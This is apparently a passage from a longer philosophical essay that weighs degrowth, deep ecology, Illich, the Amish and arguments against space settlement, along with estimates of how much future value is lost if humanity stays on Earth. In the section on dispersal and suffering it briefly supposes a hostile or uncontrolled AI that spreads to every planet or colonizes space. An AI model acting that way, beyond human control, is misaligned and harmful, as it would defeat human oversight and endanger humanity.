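Degrowth is a planned reduction of energy and material use in rich countries, meant to bring their economies within ecological limits while improving people's lives. *Degrowth can work* (Hickel, Kallis and colleagues, 2022) urges wealthy countries to stop pursuing growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what an economy produces in a year, and to scale down destructive and unnecessary production. *Post-growth* (Kallis, Hickel and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, adds that the change should be democratic and should reduce inequality. It treats a fall in GDP as a probable side effect rather than a goal. The review uses "post-growth" as an umbrella term for degrowth and related ideas, including steady-state economics, which proposes holding a society's resource use at a low, sustainable level.

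Critics often describe something harsher. In *Defining degrowth*, Parrique (2025) quotes one who called degrowth a "centrally planned recession" and another who compared it to early Christian asceticism. He attributes much of the dispute to unclear definitions. In *A response to Daniel Susskind*, he uses "degrowth" only for the transition and "post-growth" for the society that would follow. Under these definitions, rich countries would shrink their economies only temporarily, so any permanent limit would have to come from the post-growth society.

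Most of these economists do not want less technology. Hickel, in *On Technology and Degrowth*, rejects the label "anti-technology" and writes that degrowth scholarship "embraces technological change and efficiency improvements", provided they are feasible, ecologically coherent and just. The movement used to be more divided. Wilbert, in *Decolonizing the degrowth movements*, complains that it has largely abandoned its critical attitude to technology, and recalls that in 2009 the French economist Serge Latouche proposed a moratorium on technoscientific innovation. Latouche's proposal is much closer to giving up technology than anything in Hickel's work, although a moratorium need not be permanent.

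The Consilience Project, an online publication about technology and society, argues for different technology. One of its examples is leaded petrol, which a General Motors chemist proposed in 1921 to stop engines from knocking. The lead damaged children's brains, but the last country to ban the fuel for cars did so only in 2021. The publication calls the present idea of progress "immature" because it leaves out such side effects, and asks inventors to identify and deal with them in advance. This would slow some inventions and stop others, but it sets no upper limit on technology.

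Steady-state economics comes closest to proposing a permanent limit, but the limit is on the flow of energy and materials, and people could go on learning and inventing within it. A steady-state society might even reach technological maturity and still choose to consume little. Whether it got that far would depend on the limit, since a very low one might leave too little energy for large experiments, rockets or the computers that AI requires.

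### Living well with less energy

The case for limits would be weak if people needed ever more energy to live well. *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) estimates the least energy that could give everyone on Earth a decent material life in 2050. It lists people's needs and sets an amount for each. Each person gets 15 square metres of floor space, 50 litres of clean water a day, 4 kilograms of new clothing a year, and about 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres of travel a year, depending on where they live. Each household of four has a cooker, a fridge-freezer and a laptop. The estimate also includes hospitals, and schools for everyone aged 5 to 19.

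They then multiplied each amount by the energy needed to supply one unit of it, and added up the results:

*energy per person = sum over all needs of (amount × energy per unit)*

In the most efficient new buildings, for instance, heating and cooling use 20 to 60 megajoules per square metre a year, so 15 square metres need 0.3 to 0.9 gigajoules. The whole list came to an average of 15.3 gigajoules per person a year, or a steady 485 watts. The world population of 2050 would therefore need 149 exajoules a year. That is over 60 per cent less than the world used at the time of the study, and about as much as it used in the 1960s with a third as many people.

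The result depends heavily on technology. Assuming less advanced equipment raised the requirement to 26 gigajoules per person, more generous consumption raised it to 24, and both together raised it to about 40. Even the main estimate may be somewhat low, because a method that adds up needs one by one is more likely to omit something than to count it twice. The study also assumes that the world replaces all its buildings, and the researchers say little about how any society would do this.

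These figures count against the farming civilization. Around 1850, the average person used more than 20 gigajoules a year. That figure includes energy lost in converting fuel, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that advanced technology could provide hospitals, refrigeration and computers with about as much energy per person as people used then without them. Someone who wants billions of people to live well within ecological limits therefore has a strong reason to keep technology and improve it.

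Later studies support the main result. Hickel and Sullivan (2024), in *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?*, combined an updated energy estimate with one for materials and found that 8.5 billion people could have decent living standards with 30 to 44 per cent of the energy and 29 to 42 per cent of the materials that the world now uses. These totals assume an equal distribution, and Millward-Hopkins, in *Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living*, showed how much more energy a society needs if some people consume far more than others.

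Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag (2025), in *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?*, calculated this effect for each country by asking how high average consumption must be for the poorest tenth to reach the minimum for a decent life. The average has to be about (1 + *G*)/(1 − *G*) times the minimum, where *G* is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. India needs 20.5 gigajoules per person for a decent life and has an energy Gini of 0.3, so its average would have to be about 38 gigajoules, but it is only 17. The world uses about 2.5 times the energy needed for everyone to live decently, or 1.5 times the energy needed if inequality within countries stays as it is, yet half of all countries use too little.

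### Well-being without growth

Kallis and colleagues argue that growth beyond a certain income adds little to well-being, because people get used to being richer and compare themselves with neighbours who are also getting richer. They cite the Easterlin paradox, the finding that richer people and richer countries report more happiness at any one time, but happiness does not clearly rise as a country's economy grows over the years. Other economists dispute this, and Kallis and colleagues acknowledge that the result varies with the countries, the period and the measure of well-being. Recessions clearly make people unhappier, so a society that stops growing would need institutions that do not depend on growth.

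Economists have modelled such institutions for Canada and France. In both models, shorter working hours keep people employed when the economy stops growing, and transfers or a job guarantee reduce inequality. Emissions fall substantially, while public debt rises, though not to a level the modellers consider unsustainable. The models do not capture trade and capital flows well, which might matter a great deal to the first country to try this. No country is trying it yet, and none currently achieves good social outcomes within its fair share of the planet's ecological limits, although Costa Rica comes close.

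The quality of this research is disputed. Savin and van den Bergh's *Reviewing studies of degrowth* (2024) examined 561 publications with "degrowth" or "post-growth" in the title and classed almost 90 per cent as opinion rather than analysis. Only 31 analysed quantitative data, 23 analysed qualitative data and 17 used a formal model. Most of the few studies of public support concluded that degrowth was not politically feasible.

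In a reply the same year, Parrique objected that searching by title had missed much of the best empirical work, including the 2020 study of decent living energy. He also argued that a theoretical paper is not merely an opinion, and that by the same standard most of political economy would be opinion. His objection to the sample is convincing, so little can be concluded from the 90 per cent figure about the evidence on energy and human needs. The doubts about politics are harder to answer, because the missing studies are mostly about what is physically possible. Kallis and colleagues themselves write that researchers still know little about the politics that could bring about such a transition.

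This research makes it more plausible that people in the test civilizations could be content without ever-growing consumption. It does not address how much better their descendants' lives might have been with technologies nobody has yet invented. Hickel and Sullivan write that decent living is a minimum, which "certainly does not represent a ceiling", and they would use some of the spare capacity for science and innovation.

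### The deep ecology platform

Degrowth economists mostly argue from human well-being. The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess thought that this left out most of the living world. In 1973 he contrasted a "shallow" ecology movement, which fights pollution and resource depletion for the sake of people in rich countries, with a "deep" one that values other forms of life for themselves. In 1984 Naess and the American philosopher George Sessions wrote a platform of eight points for this movement:

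1. Human and non-human life on Earth have value in themselves, whether or not the non-human world is useful to people.
2. The richness and diversity of life contribute to this value and are also valuable in themselves.
3. Humans have no right to reduce that richness and diversity except to satisfy vital needs.
4. Human life and culture can flourish with a substantially smaller population, and non-human life needs such a decrease in order to flourish.
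5. Human interference with the non-human world is excessive and is rapidly getting worse.
6. Policies must therefore change, with effects on basic economic, technological and ideological structures.
7. People should come to value the quality of life above an ever higher standard of living.
8. Those who accept these points have an obligation to help bring the changes about.

The deep ecology platform is stricter than degrowth in asking for a smaller population, but it does not say how much technology people should have. Naess and Sessions deliberately left "vital needs" vague to allow for differences in climate and society, and remarked that some Arctic peoples now need snowmobiles to meet theirs. Naess wanted technology that serves each culture's goals, which calls for different technology more than for less. The platform also does not propose anything like the ecological world government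 in Bostrom's 2002 scenario. Naess admired Gandhi and was committed to nonviolence.

### Nature as a rival measure

If non-human life has intrinsic value, meaning value apart from its use to anyone, a smaller human presence can be a gain. Suppose a civilization halves its population and lets the freed land return to forest. It may achieve less, but the change is good overall if other species gain more than people lose. A renunciation could therefore forfeit most of what *humanity* might have achieved, as premise 2 requires, and still make the world better.

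A deep ecologist could accept that such a civilization has suffered an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's criteria and still deny that this is bad. They could also deny that it is an existential catastrophe under Ord's account, because humanity's potential includes the good that people can do for other species, and sharing the Earth with a flourishing biosphere might be a way of fulfilling that potential.

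The second answer is harder to defend if value is additive. Earth's biosphere is finite, while Bostrom's estimates of what a spacefaring civilization could create are astronomical, and a large enough total would outweigh the value of every forest on the planet. Additive value might even justify expansion for nature's sake, since only a technological species could carry Earth's life to other worlds or protect it from an asteroid.

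Point 3 of the platform avoids this result because it is about what people have a right to do. Someone who believes that it is wrong to kill one person to save five does not have to dispute the arithmetic. In the same way, a deep ecologist can concede that expansion would create more value and still hold that people may not destroy species to get it. But this prohibits only expansion that damages other life. It gives no reason to renounce a technology that harms no living thing, or to leave a lifeless planet alone. (Some writers do argue that lifeless worlds deserve protection, as "Giving up the settlement of space" describes.)

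### Illich and the Amish

The social critic Ivan Illich wanted limits for the sake of human freedom. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), he used "tool" broadly, to include institutions such as schools as well as machines, and asked who is in control. A *convivial* tool is one that people can use easily, as often or as seldom as they like, for purposes they choose. He gave the telephone as an example because anyone with a coin could call whomever they wanted, and no official decided what they would say.

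Illich thought many tools help people up to a point and then begin to dominate them. Cars let the first drivers go where they pleased. Once most people drive, planners spread homes, shops and workplaces too far apart to walk between. Illich called this a "radical monopoly" because it removes alternatives such as walking, as well as competitors. In *Energy and Equity* (1974) he calculated that a typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year driving his car, looking after it and earning the money to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles, an average of less than five miles an hour. Illich proposed a low speed limit for all transport, and admired the bicycle.

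Illich's argument suggests that giving up a technology can open options as well as close them. A society that limits cars loses the option of driving fast but may regain the option of living without a car. He accepted that a convivial society would keep some industry, including some centralized production, but he wanted lasting limits on the power and scale of tools. His proposal is therefore closer to a permanent ceiling than Hickel's. A superintelligence would probably fail his test, since few of the people who depended on it could understand or direct it.

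The Old Order Amish, a Christian community of around 400,000 people in North America, have practised something similar for more than a century. Each congregation of roughly 20 to 40 families follows its own rules, which members reaffirm twice a year before communion. When a new device appears, members consider how it would affect family and community life. Many congregations prohibit a telephone in the house but allow one in a shed that several families share, so that calls do not interrupt meals or replace visits. Members may ride in cars but not own them, because car owners would live and work further apart. Most refuse electricity from the public grid, but many run workshop machines on compressed air and some use solar panels.

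This is a working example of selective relinquishment. Rules differ between congregations, which sometimes allow what they once refused. The community has also grown quickly, because families are large and most young people choose baptism as adults, though they do so after schooling that usually ends at about 14.

The Amish example is much weaker evidence that all of humanity could live this way. Amish families go to modern hospitals, buy factory-made goods and live under the protection of a technologically advanced state. At the Clinic for Special Children in Pennsylvania, doctors use genetic testing to treat inherited diseases that are common among Amish and Mennonite children. If everyone had made the same choices as the Amish, nobody would have developed those tests.

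### Poverty, medicine and wild animals

A common objection to limits is that they would keep poor people poor. Economic growth has accompanied great improvements in health and income, and billions of people still lack things that people in rich countries take for granted. Degrowth economists answer that they want only rich countries to cut back. Kallis and colleagues report that researchers in the field generally agree that poor countries should raise production as far as they need to. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues call growth in energy and material use essential in the countries that consume least.

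Hickel and Sullivan add that it matters what an economy produces and who can afford it. Raising every country to Denmark's average income would require at least four times the present world output, whereas decent living for everyone requires less energy and material than people already use. This answers the charge that degrowth condemns the poor to poverty. However, Kallis and colleagues acknowledge that countries that depend on exports to rich countries could still suffer when the rich countries buy less.

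Deep ecology faces a similar objection. The Indian historian Ramachandra Guha argued in 1989 that protecting wilderness in poor countries often benefits wealthy visitors while harming villagers, and he cited tiger reserves from which the authorities had displaced people. The platform's exception for vital needs gives those villagers a claim to stay, but it doesn't specify who decides which needs are vital.

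Limits are harder to defend in medicine, because a society that caps its economy may discover fewer treatments, and people will die of diseases that a richer world would have learned to cure. Defenders of limits reply that existing medicine could still do much more. Kallis and colleagues cite data from 153 countries in which higher public health spending goes with lower child and adult mortality. The spare capacity that Hickel and Sullivan describe could also support research.

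The first reply shows that people could live longer with existing medicine, but not that they would lose nothing by discovering less. The second is better, although Kallis and colleagues also mention evidence that research is becoming less productive. If every new discovery takes more work than the last, progress will slow on a fixed research budget. Illich would have worried less about this, because he argued in *Medical Nemesis* (1975) that medicine had already begun to do more harm than good. But treatments for heart disease, childhood leukaemia and HIV have since saved many lives. The objection is overwhelming for the farming civilization, since nearly half of all children died before they grew up until modern medicine and sanitation.

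Another objection to deep ecology starts from the same concern for non-human life. Many animals produce hundreds or thousands of young, most of which starve or are eaten soon after birth. If those that can feel pain experience more suffering than enjoyment, giving land back to nature may increase suffering, and a civilization that renounced advanced technology could never do much to relieve it.

One reply is that nobody knows whether suffering outweighs pleasure in nature. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995 that it probably does, but in 2019 Zach Groff and Ng found an error in the original model and concluded that the corrected version leaves the question open. Another reply is that deep ecologists value the flourishing and diversity of life, not the balance of pleasure over pain. This is consistent, but it will not persuade someone who cares about the individual animal. Naess did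 not rely on it entirely, and thought people should relieve clear cases of extreme suffering in nature where they can. Doing this on any scale would require much more knowledge of ecology and genetics than people have now, which is a reason not to stop science here.

### The civilizations these views would produce

A society that permanently followed Hickel and Kallis would have a modest economy and advancing technology, which doesn't exactly match any of the test civilizations. It would become the Earth-only civilization only if the resource cap or a separate decision kept it from settling space. Latouche's 2009 moratorium, if never lifted, would lead almost directly to the 2010 civilization.

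The deep ecology platform could lead to either the farming or the Earth-only civilization, with far fewer people than today. The outcome depends on how strictly people read "vital needs" and on whether they can make advanced technology harmless to other species. Illich's limits would produce something between the farming and 2010 civilizations, with bicycles, telephones and simple medicine but no superintelligence. A world of Amish communities would look most like the farming civilization, with selected later machines. Its people would give up a great deal, but not permanently, because they would still reconsider their rules twice a year.

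## Giving up the settlement of space

People could stay on Earth without limiting their technology or their economy at all, as the Earth-only civilization does. What they would lose depends on which activities in space they stop, and talk of "going into space" often runs several together:

- *Exploration* means sending out telescopes, robotic probes and sometimes human visitors.
- *Use of Earth orbit* means operating satellites, for example for communication, navigation and weather forecasting.
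- *Settlement of the Solar System* means founding self-sustaining communities on Mars, on moons and asteroids, or in large habitats in space.
- *Interstellar settlement* means founding them around other stars, the nearest of which is more than four light years away.

Few writers would give up exploration or satellites. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, who made the most detailed case against settlement in *Dark Skies* (2020), supports scientific missions and wants satellites to monitor the climate and check that states obey arms-control treaties. He would give up colonizing Mars and the asteroids and building large structures in space. The philosopher Ian Stoner would let probes study Mars if they left almost no trace, but would never allow a colony there. Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, wants to postpone every kind of colonization for as long as possible,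 although most of Torres's reasons concern other stars.

Giving up settlement of the Solar System would in practice mean giving up settlement of other star systems too, since nobody is likely to build a starship without long experience of living in space. But a civilization could fill the Solar System with habitats and go no further. It would be much harder to destroy than a civilization on one planet, but it would forgo nearly all the resources that Bostrom's astronomical estimates depend on.

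### Deudney's case against settlement

In *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) calls the ballistic missile the largest space programme to date, because long-range missiles cross space on the way to their targets. They arrive in under half an hour, which leaves leaders almost no time to think. He concludes that this programme has made nuclear war more likely, and compares making access to space cheaper with making uranium enrichment cheaper.

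He then considers what would happen if colonies succeeded:

1. Self-sufficient colonies would become independent powers. The Solar System would turn into an archipelago of separate worlds with no government above them.
2. Their inhabitants would grow apart in culture and eventually in biology, especially if they used genetic engineering.
3. States with no common government have often fought each other, and worlds inhabited by different species would have even less reason for trust.
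4. The colonies would have extremely powerful weapons. Anyone who can push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth may also be able to push one onto it, and a large enough asteroid could kill everybody.
5. Earth would be badly placed to defend itself. As Boston Review explains in its account of the book, a rocket must reach about 25,000 miles an hour to escape Earth's gravity, while an attacker on the Moon or an asteroid can send weapons down much more easily.
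6. Settlement therefore increases the risk of human extinction.

The fear of asteroid weapons is older than Deudney's book. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* traces it to the American aerospace writer Dandridge Cole in the early 1960s, and the astronomer Carl Sagan made it widely known in the 1990s.

Deudney also expects settlement to encourage despotism. He thinks colonies are more likely to be "micro-totalitarian" than free, and that each would use the threat from its neighbours to justify strict rule. On Earth, a state that controlled nearby space could dominate the whole planet, and huge orbital structures would have military uses even if built for peaceful purposes. Hostile worlds would also force the people of Earth to unite and arm, and would give a world government an outside enemy to justify repression, which it would normally lack.

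*Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?* (Milligan, 2024) quotes Deudney's conclusion that ambitious expansion is undesirable "for at least several centuries". Deudney accepts that humanity must eventually leave Earth to survive, so he is proposing a long pause. Bostrom would consider the loss from such a delay tiny. However, *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney* interprets the book as recommending restraint for a few centuries "and possibly forever". The political improvements Deudney is waiting for may also never happen.

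The same summary criticizes him for saying little about advanced AI, which could disrupt his timetable. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI might speed up industrial growth so much that large-scale use of space resources begins far sooner than expected, and that whoever gets there first might gain a lasting advantage. In that case, a pause of several centuries would need an international agreement fairly soon.

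### Replies to Deudney

Al Globus of the National Space Society, which campaigns for settlement, answered Deudney in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*. He thinks asteroids make poor weapons because they are harder to aim and to hide than nuclear weapons. Engineers can save Earth from an asteroid by making it arrive a few minutes early or late, but to hit Earth with one they must predict its path very accurately, often over years or decades, and allow for effects as small as the pressure of light. A suitable asteroid may not come along for centuries, and astronomers would probably notice the change of course in time to reverse it.

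This makes an asteroid attack unlikely in an ordinary war, but it is less reassuring about a group that wants to kill everyone and is willing to wait. Globus himself mentions that a spy in the tracking organization might conceal the asteroid's new course, and suggests having several independent organizations do the tracking. Milligan adds that the same technology can be used for defence, so the greatest danger may last only for a limited period, though humanity would still have to survive it.

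Globus's best objection is that Deudney never compares a future with settlements to one without them. Nuclear missiles already exist, and giving up on settling Mars would not remove them. If a nuclear war made Earth uninhabitable, an independent colony could preserve humanity and perhaps repopulate Earth.

Globus points out that the totalitarian states of the twentieth century did not face much greater outside threats than countries that stayed free. This weakens Deudney's prediction of despotism on Earth, but not his prediction of despotism in the colonies, where somebody would control the machines that people depend on for air.

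Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, agrees with Deudney that anarchic expansion would be dangerous. Crawford blames the lack of a common government, which already endangers people on Earth, and proposes a world federation that could later include colonies. Deudney doubts that people who cannot restrain their rivalries on Earth would do so in the harsher conditions of space. But if colonies are safe only under institutions that do not yet exist, people should build those institutions first. Deudney recommends something close to this, so the two disagree less than it seems.

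### Torres on insecurity among the stars

Torres reached a similar conclusion by considering much longer distances. *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), Torres's summary of a paper published the same year, begins with the argument that people on different planets would evolve to suit different environments. They would also redesign their own bodies and minds and develop separate languages, religions and political systems. Eventually, some might be unable to communicate with others, or might doubt that the others were conscious.

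Such civilizations would have little basis for trust, which leads to what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. One civilization builds weapons to defend itself. Its neighbour cannot tell whether they are for defence, so it builds more, and the first becomes more afraid. This can end in war even if both sides want peace.

People on Earth have two main ways of escaping the dilemma, and Torres thinks neither would work between stars. The first is the "Leviathan" that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued people need, a ruler strong enough to keep order among them. But a message to a planet 20 light years away takes 20 years to arrive, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light takes 80, so no police force could respond in time. The second is deterrence, in which each side threatens to retaliate. Among perhaps billions of civilizations, a victim might not know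 which one had attacked it, and a sufficiently powerful first strike might leave nobody to retaliate. Each civilization would then have a reason to attack before its neighbours did. In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), John Danaher quotes Torres's conclusion that "the longer the delay, the better" for colonization.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, arguing that aggression and the defence of territory are products of natural selection, so minds no longer shaped by it would probably lose them. This does not answer the security dilemma, which can arise from fear and uncertainty alone. Ćirković could reply that such minds might also be better at making credible promises, but he would have to explain how they would do so over a delay of decades.

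Ćirković's objection about distance is stronger. Messages within the Solar System take minutes or hours, and messages to nearby stars take years. He says that delays of years are comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people come to live much longer than they do now. Only settlement across the whole galaxy or beyond would involve delays of many thousands of years, so Torres's argument gives little reason not to settle Mars.

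*Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb 2023) reports the analyst Kevin Kohler's estimate of how distant a territory a government can control. Judging from historical empires, Kohler put the limit at about three months for a one-way message and six months for moving an army. Mars is within both limits, since the Mariner 7 probe reached it in 128 days in 1969. The outer planets are within only the first, because messages reach them in hours but present spacecraft need more than a year. The nearest star is far outside both.

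Distance also protects civilizations from each other. If a fleet needs 80 years to arrive, its target may have changed beyond recognition by then. Torres is right that nobody could keep order across such distances, but that does not mean war would be constant or would destroy every settlement.

### Whether dispersal protects more than it endangers

The main safety argument for settlement is that a catastrophe on one world would leave the others unharmed. Gottlieb points out that this works only if the worlds are independent of each other. Suppose that over a long period there is a chance *c* of a catastrophe that kills everyone wherever they live. If that does not happen, each world has a separate chance *p* of a catastrophe that kills everybody on it. With *n* worlds:

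*risk of extinction = c + (1 − c)pⁿ*

If *c* is 5 per cent and *p* is 10 per cent, the risk is 14.5 per cent with one world and about 6 per cent with two. But if rivalry between the two worlds raises *c* to 14 per cent, the total risk is almost 15 per cent, slightly higher than if people had stayed on Earth. With *c* at 5 per cent, a third world lowers the risk only from about 6 per cent to about 5, while adding two new pairs of possible enemies. The numbers are invented, but they show that most of the benefit comes from the first few independent settlements, and that settlement cannot reduce *c*.

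Ord expects *c* to be a large part of the risk. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes his view that disease, war, tyranny and bad values would all be somewhat likely to spread between planets, and that a hostile AI would probably reach all of them. In *The Precipice* he put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, including one in ten from such an AI. Settlement could do little about the AI risk, which is more than half of the total. It would also come too late for much of the rest, since a Martian colony would need at least a century before it could feed a million people, according to an estimate Gottlieb cites.

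Asteroids are the usual example of a danger that settlement would remove. Ćirković puts the traditional estimate of the chance that one exterminates humanity at about one in 100 million per year. Even a very small yearly chance of a deliberate attack would exceed this. However, people will probably develop ways to deflect asteroids whether or not they settle space, so settlement is responsible only for any chance of misuse that it adds. Gottlieb thinks bases throughout the Solar System would also help defenders reach dangerous asteroids sooner.

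Shelters on Earth might offer some of the protection of a space settlement for much less money. The science writer Adam Becker argued in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that Earth remained a better place to live than Mars even after the impact that killed the dinosaurs. A shelter would be less useful against an engineered pandemic or a hostile world government, because its occupants would eventually have to come out.

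Early settlement would probably give humanity new enemies, or at least new military technology, before it gave much protection. After several centuries, distant and self-sufficient settlements could survive many disasters that would destroy Earth. These points support waiting, and perhaps settling only a few places at first, but not staying on Earth forever. Gottlieb cautiously favours colonization and says his argument does not require people to begin now.

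### Settlement and suffering

Some writers oppose rapid expansion even if humanity would survive it, because they give special weight to preventing suffering. Tomasik (2015), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, argues that colonizing space would probably increase total suffering. If people terraformed other planets (made them habitable for Earth's organisms), they might spread the suffering of wild animals there. In Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization*, he adds that greater computing power would make it possible to create far more suffering, for instance in simulated minds. Althaus and Gloor argue more generally, in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, that a future with many more conscious beings would multiply suffering enormously if things went even somewhat wrong.

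A larger population would also contain more happiness, so the conclusion depends on how we weigh happiness against suffering. Gottlieb describes a thought experiment in which Althaus asks how many people would have to live in a utopia before you were willing to create a world where 100 others suffer extremely. Someone who answers 100,000 is treating one person's extreme suffering as equal in weight to the happiness of a thousand people in utopia.

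If *H* is the amount of happiness in the future, *S* the amount of suffering, and *r* the weight of suffering relative to happiness, the value of the future is *H* − *rS*. Multiplying both *H* and *S* by a million multiplies this value by a million but does not change whether it is positive or negative. Settlement therefore makes a good future much better and a bad one much worse. To favour it, we need to expect the ratio of happiness to suffering to be greater than *r*, however many planets are habitable.

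Gottlieb is moderately hopeful about the ratio. He argues that people usually cause suffering as a by-product of getting something else, and that technology can provide the same thing without the suffering, as cultured meat may. But technology also made factory farming possible. Some harms might continue in space simply because the victims have no power and nobody finds it worthwhile to help them.

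Brauner and Grosse-Holz also reply in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that if humans do not colonize space, aliens or an uncontrolled AI might do it instead, perhaps with worse results. This is mainly an argument against letting humanity die out, because people in the Earth-only civilization could still prevent a dangerous AI from leaving Earth, although they could do little about distant aliens.

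If Tomasik is right, the two definitions of existential catastrophe give different results. Staying on Earth would raise the *expected* value of the future, so on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition it would be the opposite of a catastrophe. It might still destroy humanity's *potential*, because a wonderful future in space was possible, even if unlikely. Tomasik does not recommend stopping settlement. Since many people care deeply about it, he advises making a future in space better if it happens.

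### Respect for other worlds

Stoner's objection to settling Mars would apply even if colonists were happy and threatened nobody. He holds that scientists may damage an object of scientific interest only if they have no adequate alternative and the damage does not threaten what is valuable about it. He also thinks visitors to a wilderness should leave it, after a suitable time, as if they had never come. A permanent colony would violate both principles.

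In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, Gottlieb replies with an analogy. Suppose archaeologists discover a pyramid that contains our best chance of curing cancer, but they have to destroy the pyramid to get it. Gottlieb thinks most people would let them, even if the attempt had only a 30 per cent chance of success. Since the survival of humanity matters more than a cure for cancer, Gottlieb argues, it should also outweigh the scientific value of Mars.

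The analogy holds if a colony would make extinction much less likely, but the 30 per cent figure for a colony's chance of success is a guess, and cheaper protections might be available. The argument also shows only that settling Mars is permissible. Gottlieb acknowledges that an obligation to settle it would need further argument.

Religious critics object to space settlement for other reasons. In *Astrotopia* (2022), Mary-Jane Rubenstein, a scholar of religion, argues that today's space companies have inherited a Christian story that European colonizers used to justify conquest. In that story, God gives a chosen people dominion over supposedly empty land. She looks to Indigenous and other traditions in which land and rocks deserve respect whether or not anyone lives there. In January 2024 the president of the Navajo Nation, Buu Nygren, asked the US government to delay a flight carrying human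 remains to the Moon, which is sacred to the Navajo.

The comparison with colonialism is limited because Mars has no inhabitants to conquer, and Deudney avoids the comparison for this reason. Gottlieb adds that a lifeless world cannot have rights, although he agrees that building a giant roller coaster around Mars's largest volcano would be grotesque. Rubenstein's criticism still applies to who would own the new worlds and how the owners would treat them. It mostly supports settling space differently or leaving certain places alone, whereas Stoner's principles would rule out ever settling Mars.

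### Civilizations that choose not to expand

The galaxy is old enough for an expanding civilization to have crossed it many times, yet we see no aliens. Astronomers call this the Fermi paradox. One possible answer is that advanced civilizations generally stay at home. If so, humanity would not be unusual in doing the same.

In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) argues that advanced civilizations are more likely to optimize than to expand, staying compact and making better use of what they have. An earlier paper, *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, compares them to city-states and notes that colonial expansion has been an exception in human history. The model depends on advanced minds losing the biological urge to multiply and preferring efficiency and quick communication to territory. It is consistent with Ćirković's reply to Torres, because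 a compact civilization could still use space technology to protect itself.

A civilization like this would probably be technologically mature, and its members might consider themselves entirely successful. But if the civilization has found an extremely efficient way to create something valuable, it could presumably create more of that thing around other stars. On the total view, it would still be giving up most of the possible value.

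*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), by Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum, challenges the assumption that civilizations can grow exponentially for long. Those that try may exhaust their resources and collapse, leaving only slow-growing ones. According to *The Grass of the Universe* (2024), the survivors would tend to have degrowth, post-growth or steady-state economies.

If fast expansion always ends in collapse, a civilization that gives it up loses nothing, because it could never have sustained it. But settlement can be slow. At an average of a thousandth of the speed of light, colonists could cross the galaxy's 100,000 light years in 100 million years, about one per cent of the galaxy's age. The model therefore gives a good reason to expand slowly, but a much weaker reason never to settle space at all.

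Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, base their model on cities, whose output and energy use can grow faster than in proportion to their population. A simplified version of the mathematics shows why this causes trouble. If a population *N* grows at the rate *aN^β*, with *β* greater than 1, it would become infinite after a finite time:

*T = 1 / ((β − 1) a N₀^(β − 1))*

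Here *a* is a constant and *N₀* is the starting population. A real population cannot become infinite, so the society must either collapse or find an innovation that resets the process. After each reset the society is larger, so the next crisis comes sooner. With *β* = 1.15, each doubling of the starting population shortens the time to the crisis by about a tenth. Wong and Bartlett suggest that a civilization connected like one global city would eventually face crises faster than it could innovate, a condition they call burnout. It could avoid burnout through a "homeostatic awakening", a deliberate change from growth to stability.

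In this model, the civilizations that succeed are those that stop growing. However, *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained* argues that continued growth, with periods of reorganization, is more likely than the model allows. Applying statistics about cities to every civilization in the universe is also a large extrapolation. A stable population could still found a few colonies, since the model limits how fast a society grows, not where it lives.

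The economist Robin Hanson thinks a united civilization might forbid expansion. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he imagines a world government that controls economic competition, population growth and changes in people's values. Independent colonies could abandon its rules, grow without limit and later outcompete the home world. They would also lower the status of the government's leaders. The leaders might therefore ban interstellar colonies, even though their descendants would then be at a disadvantage if they ever met an expanding civilization.

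*Beware future filters* (Hanson 2010) calculates how strong such obstacles might be. We can see more than 10²⁰ stars, and none has produced a visible interstellar civilization, so something must reduce each star's chance of producing one by a factor of at least 10²⁰. If even a tenth of this filter, measured in powers of ten, is still ahead of us, our chance of spreading to the stars is less than one in 100. One possible explanation is that people always try to stop colonization and always succeed. The calculation doesn't show whether stopping it would be right. The whole filter may also be behind us, if life or intelligence hardly ever begins.

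Hanson also points out that a ban has to work every time, because a single group that escapes could settle the galaxy. Ćirković's model has a similar weakness, since even a few civilizations inclined to expand would be visible. Hanson's government could prevent every escape only by controlling everyone who might build a starship. It would resemble the regimes in Bostrom's scenarios more than the Earth-only civilization, whose people stay by choice.

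## How much value would be lost

A civilization that never leaves Earth, or never gets past the technology of 2010, gives up whatever its descendants could have done with the rest of the universe. Bostrom measures that loss in years of human life, and his totals are so large that an error of a few orders of magnitude hardly changes the comparison. It is harder to say how much the extra years are worth.

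### Bostrom's estimates

Bostrom starts with people who stay on Earth. If the planet can support a billion of them and remains habitable for a billion years, the future can hold:

*10⁹ people × 10⁹ years = 10¹⁸ life-years*

That is 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each.

For people who settle space, he estimates how far colonists could ever travel in an expanding universe and how many stars lie within that distance. He assumes one habitable planet for every thousand stars, each supporting a billion people for a billion years, which gives a total of at least 10³⁴ life-years. Earth, like each of the other planets, would support 10¹⁸ life-years, so even an ideal Earth-bound future would contain only about one part in 10¹⁶ of the possible human life.

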